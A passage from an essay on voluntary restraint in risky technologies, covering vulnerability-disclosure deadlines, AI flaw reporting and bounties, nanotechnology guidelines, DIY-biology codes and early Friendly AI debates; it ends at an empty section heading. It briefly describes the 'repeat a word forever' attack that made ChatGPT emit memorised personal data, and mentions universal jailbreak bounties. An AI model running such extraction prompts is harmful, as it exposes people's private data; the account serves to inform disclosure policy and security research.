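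The people making the request were also different. Berg and his colleagues were giving up their own experiments, which was visible evidence of their sincerity, while most of those who signed the 2023 letter had no large training run to cancel. Grace observes that leading biologists ran the campaign over gene splicing, whereas in 2015 AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. By 2026 the heads of the AI companies were writing the proposals themselves. They also had much more to lose than the biologists, since a biologist who waited until February 1975 risked coming second to a discovery, while an AI company that waits seven months may lose its customers, its best staff and the money for its next model.

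Campaigners can choose how long a pause to ask for and how work would resume. Cook-Deegan compares the biologists to racing drivers who will hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines. The 2025 statement asked for something close to a permanent limit. The 2023 letter asked for a short pause, but left the shared safety protocols to be written during it, with no meeting scheduled to decide whether they were good enough. Anthropic's 14-day wait ends when the time is up, whether or not anyone has learned that the model is safe.

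## Publishing flaws on a deadline: software security

A moratorium can fail if a single important builder refuses to join. In the 1990s, people who looked for security flaws in software found they could put pressure on builders without their agreement by publishing the flaws, at first with little warning and later on a date they announced in advance.

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner didn't intend, such as read other people's passwords. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of the mistake, and a *patch* is an update that corrects it. Security researchers call the builder the *vendor*.

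### When vendors could ignore a report

For years, someone who found a vulnerability could do little except write to the vendor and wait. Writing a patch took engineers away from new features, and customers wouldn't leave over a flaw they had never heard of. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* reports that vendors often dismissed reports as "theoretical" and told customers that the only threat came from the hackers themselves.

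The Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University published warnings, but they were vague. In *Pro Disclosure* (Corey, 1994), a reader complained that he often finished reading one without knowing what the bug was. Many systems shared the same old Unix code, so people running a version that CERT had not listed couldn't tell whether they were at risk. In the same discussion, Simmons (1994) hoped that the time between finding a bug and fixing it widely might fall from years to months.

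That discussion took place on Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin had started in November 1993. Anyone could post the full details of a vulnerability, and at first nobody screened the messages. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, describe people with NASA and university addresses trading details with underground hackers. The list had 2,500 subscribers in May 1995 and more than 40,000 by February 2000. Its members published everything, sometimes including a working exploit, so that administrators would learn as much as attackers did. This practice became known as *full disclosure*.

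Hackers were harshest toward Microsoft. In March 1997 a free-software developer, Jeremy Allison, released a program that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw and that customers should protect their administrator accounts. That summer some Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's loudest critics. One of them, Peiter Zatko, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes. Hackers later released tools that were harder to dismiss, such as Back Orifice, which let a beginner take control of someone else's Windows computer.

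By 2002 Bill Gates was calling security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company was hiring hackers who had been its enemies. Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers much of the credit for the change, but several destructive computer worms had also spread in 2001 and may have influenced Microsoft as much.

### From full disclosure to a fixed date

Full disclosure hurt the vendor's customers as well as the vendor, and critics compared it to extortion. The obvious compromise was to give the vendor a head start. In 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote a policy that other researchers could adopt. It gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. The researcher was supposed to help with the fix and hold off publishing if the vendor replied and kept in touch, but could publish if the vendor went silent.

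CERT moved in the same direction that October. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq's readers that CERT would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT could change the date in special cases, such as when attackers were already using the flaw. With this policy, CERT partly accepted the argument of Bugtraq, which had begun seven years earlier, largely out of frustration with CERT.

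This practice of reporting a flaw privately and then publishing it after a fixed time is called *coordinated disclosure*. Some companies also use the term when the vendor chooses the publication date. Project Zero (2019) reports that Google's researchers let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months while some flaws were never fixed.

### A disclosure, step by step

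Google set up the Project Zero team in 2014 to find serious flaws in anyone's software. The team is hardly grassroots, since its members work for one of the world's largest software companies and it sends many of its reports to Google's competitors. But it keeps the best public records of how disclosure deadlines work, and it encourages independent researchers to set deadlines too.

On day 0 the researcher sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw that states the 90-day deadline. The researcher has already done the work of finding the flaw and may have taken a legal risk. In 2005, for example, Cisco went to court to stop Michael Lynn from repeating a conference talk about security flaws in its routers.

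The vendor then has to spend engineers' time reproducing the problem, fixing it and testing the fix. Meanwhile, its users face a risk they don't know about, because an attacker may have found the same flaw.

From 2021 until November 2026, if a vendor patched a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch on day 47 and publication on day 77. Customers used those 30 days to install the update, which took some effort. Attackers could use them to compare the old and new versions and work out what had changed.

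If a vendor had not patched a flaw by day 90, Google normally published it that day. A vendor that promised a patch within the next 14 days could get an extension. Google added this extension in February 2015, after it had published Apple and Microsoft flaws at the deadline, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. In one case, the vendor's monthly update had been due two days after the deadline.

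A researcher who has found a flaw can set a deadline for publishing it without the vendor's consent. Suppose an urgent patch costs the vendor 3, while leaving a secret flaw alone costs it 1 on average, because an attack may never come. The vendor will wait. But if the researcher threatens to publish on a set date, and publication of an unpatched flaw would cost the vendor 5 in emergency work and lost customers, the vendor will patch before then. The threat is credible because researchers build their reputations by publishing. Szilard was in a much weaker position in 1939, because he needed Joliot to give up publishing his fission results.

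When a vendor misses the deadline, users suffer most of the harm, though they had no say. The threat of publication is also weak against a vendor whose customers ignore security news or have no alternative product.

### Do deadlines speed up patches?

The best-known measurement is from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*. They used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws with and without public disclosure. Disclosure made a vendor 137 per cent more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The latter estimate was 35 days in a later version of the study, according to *The Sound of Silence* (2020).

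The 137 per cent can be read as an increase in a vendor's daily chance of finishing the patch. If that chance is small and the same every day, and the patch would take 50 days on average, multiplying the chance by 2.37 cuts the average to 21 days.

However, nobody assigned flaws to public or private disclosure at random. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted a simple curve of how long flaws in the 2001 to 2003 data survived, and it did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. One possible reason is that researchers report the most serious flaws privately and vendors fix those first anyway. Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity, so their estimate deserves more weight than the simple curve, but it depends on whether they adjusted for the right things.

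By July 29, 2025, Project Zero had applied its 90-day deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities. It had published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent in time. It had granted only ten exceptions, including one that gave vendors 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in computer processors. The team says one vendor became 40 per cent faster at fixing flaws over seven years.

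The headline figure slightly overstates how well vendors have met the 90-day deadline. Since the grace period began, they have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the extra fortnight, so 15 per cent still missed the original deadline. The same figures imply that about 17 per cent missed it before the grace rule (35 of 204). Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the extra fortnight, although some vendors presumably used it only because it was there. The comparison with the years when vendors chose the date is stronger evidence for deadlines, but Google describes those years only in general terms.

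### Does publication arm attackers?

In October 2001, Microsoft's security response manager made the classic case against full disclosure in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). Culp pointed out that the worms Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda all used vulnerabilities for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. Some even reused the published code and file names. This is good evidence that publication helped the people who wrote the worms.

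Culp also conceded that vendors had released patches before the worms appeared, some as much as a year earlier, and that few people had installed them. He took this as proof that publication does not spur users to protect themselves. But it also means keeping quiet until a patch was ready would not have protected most of the victims. Shortly after Code Red, Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, called full disclosure a "necessary evil" in a commentary of that title (Levy, 2001).

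Later data supports part of Culp's case. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2019. When exploit code came out before the patch, which was fairly rare, attackers got a 47-day head start on defenders, according to SC Media.

Defenders of disclosure usually reply that someone else may already know about the flaw. USENIX (1999) carried an early version of this argument. Project Zero repeats it, but admits that nobody can say how often attackers have found the same bug first. The team adds that it typically publishes only one flaw from the chain needed for an attack, so an attacker would still have to do a lot of work to cause harm.

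The dispute depends on how much more dangerous a flaw is when it is public than when it is secret. As a rough example, if a deadline gets 96 of 100 flaws fixed 20 days sooner but leaves the other 4 public without a patch for 30 days, it removes 1,920 days of secret exposure and adds 120 days of public exposure. The deadline then does more good than harm unless a day of public exposure is over 16 times as dangerous as a day of secret exposure. It may well not be if the published flaw is only one of several an attacker needs, but it easily could be if the publication includes a complete exploit that any beginner can run.

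### AI shortens the deadline

AI has changed both sides of that calculation. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on November 13, 2026, that Project Zero was dropping the extra 30 days and the grace period. The team now publishes every flaw 90 days after the report, fixed or not. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

| Patch reaches users | Publication under the 2021 rule | With a 90-day limit | With a 30-day limit |
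|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 30, 53 days before the patch |
| Day 100, with grace | Day 120 | Day 90, 10 days before the patch | Day 30, 70 days before the patch |

Silvanovich's reasons all concern AI language models. These models make it more likely that an attacker will find the same bug during the 90 days. They can also work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that withholding the details for another month protects hardly anyone. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. Kovacs (2026) reports that, in a Google analysis, flaws discovered by AI were also more likely to let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine.

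These reasons weaken an argument Project Zero used to make, that publishing an unpatched flaw does little harm because turning a report into an attack takes a lot of skilled work. If AI now does much of that work, publishing on day 30 without a patch is more dangerous than it was. Vendors raised a similar worry when the team consulted them, so the team is lowering the limit in stages.

The 30-day limit will be hard to meet. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the team's 2026 reports, and vendors had closed 57 of them by November 3. They closed 54 within 90 days, but only 36 within 60 and 19 within 30. Vendors will probably speed up when they have to, and Microsoft has already fixed one flaw in 8 days. Another six reports were overdue and unfixed, five of them for flaws in Google's own Pixel phones or Android software.

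A closed report doesn't necessarily mean that users are safe, either. For 46 of the 57, the list has no date on which any user's device is known to have received the fix. Willis (2025) described how a chip maker may fix a flaw long before the phone makers that use the chip pass the fix on. Project Zero responded by announcing each new report within about a week, naming the product but not the flaw, so that phone makers would know a fix was coming.

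Small open-source projects may struggle most with tighter deadlines. Volunteers maintain many of them, and a volunteer with a day job cannot hire more people as a large company can. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities, over a quarter of which still had no patch 30 days after they became public.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

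Researchers have tried to handle flaws in AI models in the same way. In July 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30, waited 90 days and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* at the end of November.

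The case also shows why the method fits AI models badly. OpenAI could block requests to repeat a word forever, but the model would still have memorised the data, and another prompt might bring it out. Nobody can find the part of a model that makes it give dangerous advice in one conversation out of a thousand, as a programmer often can with a faulty line of code. People may not agree that an answer is a flaw. The same trick often works on models from several companies, so a researcher who reports it to only one of them leaves the others exposed. If a company has released a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

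Most leading models also run on the company's own computers, where outsiders can't inspect them. Silvanovich notes that Project Zero has always had trouble deciding whether a bug in code like this is fixed. Her team solved the problem by publishing on the deadline anyway.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would file standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct, while companies would accept reports on a wide range of problems and promise not to sue. A shared channel would pass each report to every company it might affect. The year before, many of the same people had asked companies to protect good-faith testers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits. Testing a model's safeguards often breaks the terms of service, so researchers risk losing the accounts they need for their work. Since 2022,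 American prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue or close accounts. It is also unclear how far the policy covers someone who tests a chatbot for bias, as others had done with face recognition.

Companies have preferred to pay for reports on their own terms. OpenAI's bounty programme of April 2023 offered up to $20,000 for ordinary security bugs but excluded the content of the model's responses. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get past its biology safeguards, but entrants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes do find flaws, but a researcher who has signed such an agreement can no longer set a deadline for publication, so the company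 can take as long as it likes to fix the flaw, as vendors could before Bugtraq.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In this case, the builders of a risky technology had found flaws in mathematics that other people rely on. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the timing of the discoveries, and gave no date for publishing them.

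The public had heard about the matter three days earlier through government notices that seemed to conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two notices of December 2. One, from three federal bodies including the National Security Agency (NSA), reported no immediate and widespread threat. The other, from the NSA alone, warned of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The companies' statement says there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected.

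There are good reasons to keep a mathematical weakness in an encryption algorithm secret. No single vendor can patch it, because every organisation that uses the algorithm has to replace the algorithm, which can take years. Replacement also doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, so a longer delay seems reasonable for a weakness of this kind.

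But secrecy also makes the claims hard to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, neither of which affected any system in use. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could verify such an attack in a few hours by running the code against a weakened version of the scheme. For the December findings, outsiders have to rely on the companies and governments. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

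Someone who runs a bank's computers or owns bitcoin has been warned without learning whether they are at risk, much as Corey was in 1994. They can only follow the general advice to move to the new standards. With a private deadline, they would at least have known how long they had. The secrecy also depends on nobody else finding the same weaknesses soon, but two companies had just found them separately, and they point out in their own statement that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too.

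Both companies did set themselves a deadline, promising to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Outsiders will be able to check this for the companies' websites, where anyone who connects can see which kind of encryption the connection uses, but not for their internal systems.

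## Codes written ahead of the technology: nanotechnology and do-it-yourself biology

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a company that already has a product and customers. Some technical communities have tried to act much earlier, by writing a code of conduct before there was anything to sell. At that stage nobody has built a factory to do what the code forbids, so builders give up very little by agreeing to it. They also don't know yet which of them will succeed, which makes it hard to push for rules that favour themselves.

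Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who helped write one of these codes, gives further reasons in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003). He argues that people find it harder to think carefully about a technology once it is nearly ready and the debate has become heated. In his view, Congress tends to discover new technologies through alarming press coverage and then legislate in haste, so it helps to have carefully considered rules ready. He also expected researchers who had absorbed a norm to notice misconduct that no inspector would see, and to pass the norm on to their co-workers.

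Builders sign an early code while restraint requires them to give up almost nothing. Once the product arrives, they have more to give up, and so they have the usual reason to free-ride on the restraint of others. The code holds only if breaking it would hurt a builder in some other way, such as losing its standing among colleagues or losing staff who refuse to work that way.

### Rules for machines that copy themselves

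Molecular nanotechnology is the idea of building products atom by atom with tiny programmable machines. K. Eric Drexler made it famous in his book *Engines of Creation*, and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in Palo Alto, California, started in 1986 in response to the book. People were most frightened of the self-replicating machine, or replicator, which carries the tools and instructions to build a copy of itself. If one escaped and could use ordinary matter as raw material, it might copy itself indefinitely, a scenario known as "grey goo".

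In February 1999 about a dozen people, including Drexler and Reynolds, spent a weekend drafting guidelines in Monterey, California, a few miles from Asilomar. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, recalls that the group was still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when *Wired* printed an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy in April 2000. Joy's warning about self-replicating technologies brought the subject to a much larger public. Foresight published the guidelines that June. Neil Jacobstein, who chaired a sister institute, led most of the later revisions, up to version 6 in 2006.

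The main design rules are clearest in version 4, which the Foresight Institute issued in 2004:

| Rule | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Developers avoid replicators except in approved and controlled circumstances | Accidents with replicators of any kind |
| A replicator depends on something found only where people deliberately supply it, such as an exotic fuel | An escaped machine multiplying outdoors |
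| Any error in copying a replicator's instructions destroys them | Evolution into something its designers did not intend |
| Manufacturing devices run on encrypted instructions | Theft and reprogramming |
| Designs limit proliferation and leave an audit trail | Copies that nobody can trace |

The rule against evolution is the least obvious. When a bacterium copies its DNA with a small mistake, the copy usually still works, and occasionally it works better. Under the guidelines, a replicator would store its instructions in a code that becomes unreadable if a single piece is wrong, so a faulty copy would fail. An earlier version, which Reynolds quotes, only "discouraged" evolution, but by 2004 replicators had to be incapable of it. The rule about outside supplies follows the same idea as Sydney Brenner's weakened bacteria. Another design left the instructions out of the machine and had an operator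 broadcast them.

These are good engineering ideas, and a designer could tell whether a machine met most of them, but outsiders had no way to check. Version 4 turned the guidelines into scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments gave themselves 0 to 5 points for each item. A fully compliant company would score 40. The institute said that precise scoring was not necessary at this stage, and that laboratory certification, random inspections and legal penalties might come eventually.

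Zyvex, one of the first nanotechnology companies, gave the guidelines their most enthusiastic endorsement. Its chief executive, Jim Von Ehr, said in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) that Zyvex fully supported the guidelines, which two of its senior scientists had helped prepare. He also wanted funding agencies, even military ones, to require a pledge of adherence before paying for advanced work. This was the effort's most promising idea, because the NIH gene-splicing guidelines that Foresight used as its model were backed by grant money. But no agency seems to have adopted it. Jacobstein admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made it hard to win acceptance.

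*Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) concludes that the guidelines had "little direct regulatory impact" because the technology they covered still did not exist. The closest any project came to following them was a 2004 study of possible self-replicating machines, which General Dynamics carried out for NASA. Its author took care to propose designs consistent with the guidelines. This suggests the guidelines had some influence, but the study produced only paper designs, so nobody had to give up a working machine.

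Abbott and colleagues also credit the guidelines with helping to build a strong ethical consensus against autonomous replicators. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that the field had little to lose by avoiding replicators. Drexler was its best-known advocate, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would not need them, because a factory full of small specialised machines would be simpler and more efficient.

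### The industry that came instead

The nanotechnology that companies actually sold consisted of very fine particles, tubes and coatings, less than 100 billionths of a metre across, for products such as sunblock and electronics. These materials cannot copy themselves. The worry is that people may inhale them or absorb them through the skin, and that some may pass from the blood into the brain. Rules about encrypted instructions and exotic fuels were no use against these risks. Foresight added the materials to later versions of its guidelines, and in 2004 it asked for early research on their toxicity, but by then the industry was already growing without it.

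Regulators also tried a voluntary approach. In January 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a programme with two parts. In the basic part, companies would submit what they already knew about their nanomaterials, and in the in-depth part they would help pay for new tests. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), officials approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoke at over 30 meetings to recruit participants. By December 2008, 29 companies or associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to the in-depth part. The agency judged that the programme could "be considered successful", although many of the gaps in safety data remained.

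Abbott and colleagues report that the final figures were barely higher, at 31 companies and 132 materials in the basic part and still only four companies in the other. About 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the American market never appeared in the basic reports. Many of the reports lacked data on hazards or exposure, and many companies marked some of their data as confidential. The EPA inferred that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials" and ended the programme in December 2009. Britain and Australia set up similar voluntary schemes.

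Companies had sensible reasons to stay away. Taking part brought them few benefits and might attract attention from regulators, campaigners and journalists. Some were unsure what the EPA would do with the data, and others did not want their products called nanotechnology. Sending in existing data was a small burden, but it was enough to put most of them off.

Companies responded differently when the EPA used its legal powers. After it began to require a 90-day inhalation study for each new carbon nanotube product, twelve producers formed a consortium in March 2010 to work out a shared testing programme with the agency. They wanted to save money by testing a few representative materials together instead of every product separately. Even so, three times as many companies were now prepared to organise new safety tests as had joined the in-depth programme.

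Other voluntary codes for nanotechnology fared little better. The European Commission adopted one for research in 2008 and later found that few people knew about it and that its principles were too general to apply easily. A risk framework by the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense was downloaded about 10,000 times, and the international standards body ISO built a standard on it. But there is little public information about whether companies that downloaded it changed anything. Abbott and colleagues reviewed eleven schemes and found that none included significant monitoring or strong incentives for companies to comply.

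### Amateur biologists write a code

Do-it-yourself biologists do genetic experiments outside universities and companies, as a hobby, as art or in the hope of starting a business. They had a more immediate reason to write a code than the nanotechnologists, because the police were already interested in them. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) reports that FBI agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 on suspicion that they held dangerous chemicals. Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell then started DIYbio.org, an online meeting place, partly so that amateurs could think through safety and regulation together.

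In 2011 DIYbio.org organised two congresses with help from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Delegates from five European countries met in London in May, and members of six North American groups met in San Francisco in July. Each congress drafted a code, and both codes are on DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics* page. Both include openness, education, wide access to biotechnology and peaceful purposes. The North American delegates added a principle in praise of tinkering, while the Europeans added modesty ("Know you don't know everything") and a duty to remain accountable for upholding the code.

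The entire safety rule in both codes is "Adopt safe practices". A hobbyist cannot tell from these three words whether an experiment is acceptable, whereas a biologist could tell from the gene-splicing request of 1974. In 2013, for example, a group in California raised almost $500,000 from the public to make a glowing plant, and offered more than 6,000 backers genetically modified seeds to grow at home. The American code includes the rule "Respect the environment", which both the group and its critics could have claimed to be following.

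Some amateurs objected to caution on principle. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* (2022) describes the *Biopunk Manifesto*, a 2010 talk in which Meredith Patterson defended people's right to direct their own research and rejected the precautionary principle as a paternalistic attempt to silence researchers. People with such different views could probably have agreed only on a short, vague code.

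Neither code has been formally revised since 2011, though the tools have improved a great deal. A *New Yorker* writer with almost no experience in genetics later bought a $209 kit and made *E. coli* that could resist the antibiotic streptomycin in a weekend. The experiment was not especially dangerous, because such bacteria are already common, but it shows how much a beginner can now do. Amateurs have written newer documents. In 2019 an international meeting adopted twelve principles phrased as questions, such as "How will we hold each other accountable?" A year later a group of amateurs launched a 260-page biosafety handbook, which is far more practical than either code.

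### House rules

Community laboratories, where members share equipment and pay a monthly fee, set much stricter rules than the codes do. At BioCurious in Sunnyvale, California, members must have a safety group review every project and tell the laboratory in advance about any chemicals they bring. They may not inject anything into people or take genetically modified material home. Everyone who does wet-laboratory work there must first attend a safety session, whatever their qualifications, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014). At Genspace in Brooklyn, the directors assess each new member and project, and consult university professors and biosafety officers when they lack the expertise themselves.

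Most of these laboratories allow only work at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest official level, which covers organisms that pose no significant health risk. Counter Culture Labs in the San Francisco Bay Area also allows Level 2, where hazards can be moderate.

A laboratory controls its equipment, so it can enforce its rules by excluding members, whether for an afternoon or for good. In Maurer's terms, the laboratory has some private power, and it has a reason to use it because a serious accident could close the laboratory. But a member who can afford a freezer and a spare room can work without the laboratory.

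The FBI has also given community laboratories a reason to behave well. After the raids it changed its approach, and in 2009 it began sending observers to amateur meetings. It held conferences with leading amateurs in 2011 and 2012, where each side explained its concerns, and some laboratories now keep agents informed about their experiments. Bobe joked in 2010 that 30 per cent of the people on the DIYbio mailing list were spammers and the other 70 per cent were law enforcement. It is hard to credit the codes alone for good conduct, because anyone who did something alarming in a community laboratory could expect the FBI to hear about it.

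*Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) provides the best numbers, from a Wilson Center survey of 359 people in early 2013. Only 8 per cent worked exclusively at home. Of the 210 people who answered the question on biosafety, just 12 had worked with Level 2 organisms in the previous two years, mostly human cell lines. Fewer than half had put a gene into bacteria, so hardly anyone could have engineered a pathogen capable of causing an epidemic. Three-quarters opposed extra government oversight at the time, but 43 per cent thought there should be some in future.

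The survey is reassuring about those who answered it, but it probably missed the people who matter most, those working alone and in secret, because Grushkin and colleagues recruited through the DIYbio message board, group laboratories and community leaders. They estimated the community at 3,000 to 4,000 people. Brookings' *Do it yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* (2017) counts nearly 30,000 in the United States alone, though this includes followers and enthusiasts. It describes most do-it-yourself biologists as having little or no formal training, whereas 46 per cent of the survey's respondents had a master's degree or a doctorate, in any subject. The Wilson Center had also helped to bring about the codes, and Bobe contributed to the survey questions.

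Later research mostly supports the favourable picture. Sundaram argues in *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* (2021) that debates about regulation tend to ignore how much oversight these laboratories already have. In *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (2023), Wexler, Choi and colleagues studied amateurs working on the pandemic and found that most valued safety. Mehlman and colleagues know of no reports of dangerous lapses in community laboratories.

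### A man with his own supplies

During a live video stream in 2017, Josiah Zayner injected himself with DNA meant to disable a gene that limits muscle growth, but it didn't work. BioCurious's rules would have barred him from doing this in its laboratory, but he didn't need anyone's laboratory because he ran The Odin, the company that sold the $209 kit. Exclusion would have harmed him very little, and the publicity may even have helped his business. Whether he broke the 2011 code is also debatable, since he was risking only his own health.

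The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded that year by announcing that it was illegal to sell gene therapy kits for self-administration without its approval. In 2019 California passed a law requiring a warning label on such kits, but *MIT Technology Review* found that no product on sale met the law's definition of a kit. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2019, Zayner suggested that experimenters who worked with patients might move to countries with less oversight. By 2023 the FDA had taken no action against any individual experimenter.

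### Did the codes change anything?

Supporters of early codes can argue that such codes shape habits and vocabulary long before anyone has to obey them. Foresight's list gave designers a standard way to talk about safe replicators, and the NASA study used it. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI, soon wrote guidelines of its own. Amateur biologists who argue about safety today do so in a community that has officially supported it since 2011.

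Sceptics can answer that these promises prove nothing because they were easy to keep. Nobody was building replicators, and "Adopt safe practices" doesn't forbid anything in particular. The biology codes appear to have succeeded, but they may not have made laboratories more careful. Genspace and BioCurious both sent people to San Francisco in 2011, so the code may have recorded what careful laboratories were already doing.

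The sceptics have the better case on the codes themselves. No builder is known to have given up anything valuable because of either one, and most nanomaterial companies would not even fill in a form. The house rules do require both sides to give something up. A laboratory that turns away a project loses a member's fees, and a member who accepts its rules gives up experiments that he could try at home. If the codes helped anywhere, they probably did so by making such rules seem normal to newcomers.

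Mehlman and colleagues point out that comparable hobbies, such as amateur rocketry and ham radio, do not rely entirely on self-regulation. They propose a voluntary review board for amateur experiments, which would offer liability insurance to people who submit their plans. Rocket clubs already insure their members. Joy made a similar suggestion to Foresight in 2000, and the guidelines later included insurance discounts for companies that complied. Either scheme would reward careful builders, but someone has to pay for it. In 2013 DIYbio.org started a free service that let amateurs ask professional biosafety experts questions, but later had to close it because liability insurance cost too much.

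## Early attempts to question AGI projects, 1999 to 2018

Some of the people who worried about self-replicating machines also took an interest in a much smaller circle that hoped to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work people can do. Around 2000 this circle had no successful products and very little money. It did much of its arguing by email, and the few people trying to build AGI were often on the same mailing lists as the few who feared it.

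### From speeding up AI to questioning it

In April 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19, announced a list for "Singularitarians". They expected a Singularity, the moment when minds smarter than ours start to drive technology, and wanted to bring it about "as fast as possible", as Yudkowsky wrote in *LIST* (1999). He approved every member himself and asked them to keep posts semi-confidential. Members could not debate ethics or whether a future was desirable in principle, although they could briefly cite a moral principle against a specific proposal. He was ready to relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who was interested, because the group had plenty of intelligence but little money. Because the list was private and meant to speed up AI, it was poorly suited to holding AI's builders to account.

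Two years later Yudkowsky was writing mainly about how AI could go wrong. He worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Grace's study of Asilomar. The argument moved to two other lists, SL4 and Ben Goertzel's AGI list. SL4 was named after the top level on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about the future is. Goertzel was trying to build AGI himself.

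### Guidelines for a machine that rewrites itself

In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an almost book-length background text for its much shorter Guidelines on Friendly AI. "Friendly" meant that an AI capable of planning in the real world would help people and not harm them. Yudkowsky assumed that such an AI might improve itself far beyond human ability in a very short time, which he called a hard takeoff, so its builders couldn't rely on keeping it stupid, deceiving it or locking it up. It would have to keep wanting to be Friendly while it rewrote its own code.

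A builder needed most of the design in place before a hard takeoff was even remotely possible, according to a summary in Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*:

- The AI can keep learning what Friendliness requires, and it treats what its programmers tell it as evidence that may be wrong.
- It understands how it came to exist, including what its programmers were trying to do, so it can recognise their slips as slips. Yudkowsky called this "causal validity semantics".
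- Its programmers understand the network of principles that it uses to choose between moral beliefs.
- If it is about to improve very fast, it holds off while its programmers catch up. This was a "controlled ascent".

If a programmer mistypes a rule, an AI that has only the rule will follow it, but one that also knows why the programmer wrote it can work out that something is wrong.

The controlled ascent resembles the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in 2026. Yudkowsky saw that any such wait must be short compared with the project's lead, or a rival that doesn't wait will overtake it.

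He didn't expect free riding to be a serious problem, though, because he thought Friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI. A project would gain very little by skipping it. Builders A and B would likewise both show restraint unprompted if it cost them less than 2 instead of 3.

The one exception was if computing power became so cheap that builders could breed AIs by trial and error without understanding them. Friendliness would then be the largest expense, and a project that cheated would finish first. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred. For illustration, if each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that none cheated would be 60 per cent with ten projects and about 0.6 per cent with a hundred.

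### Why the guidelines had no enforcement

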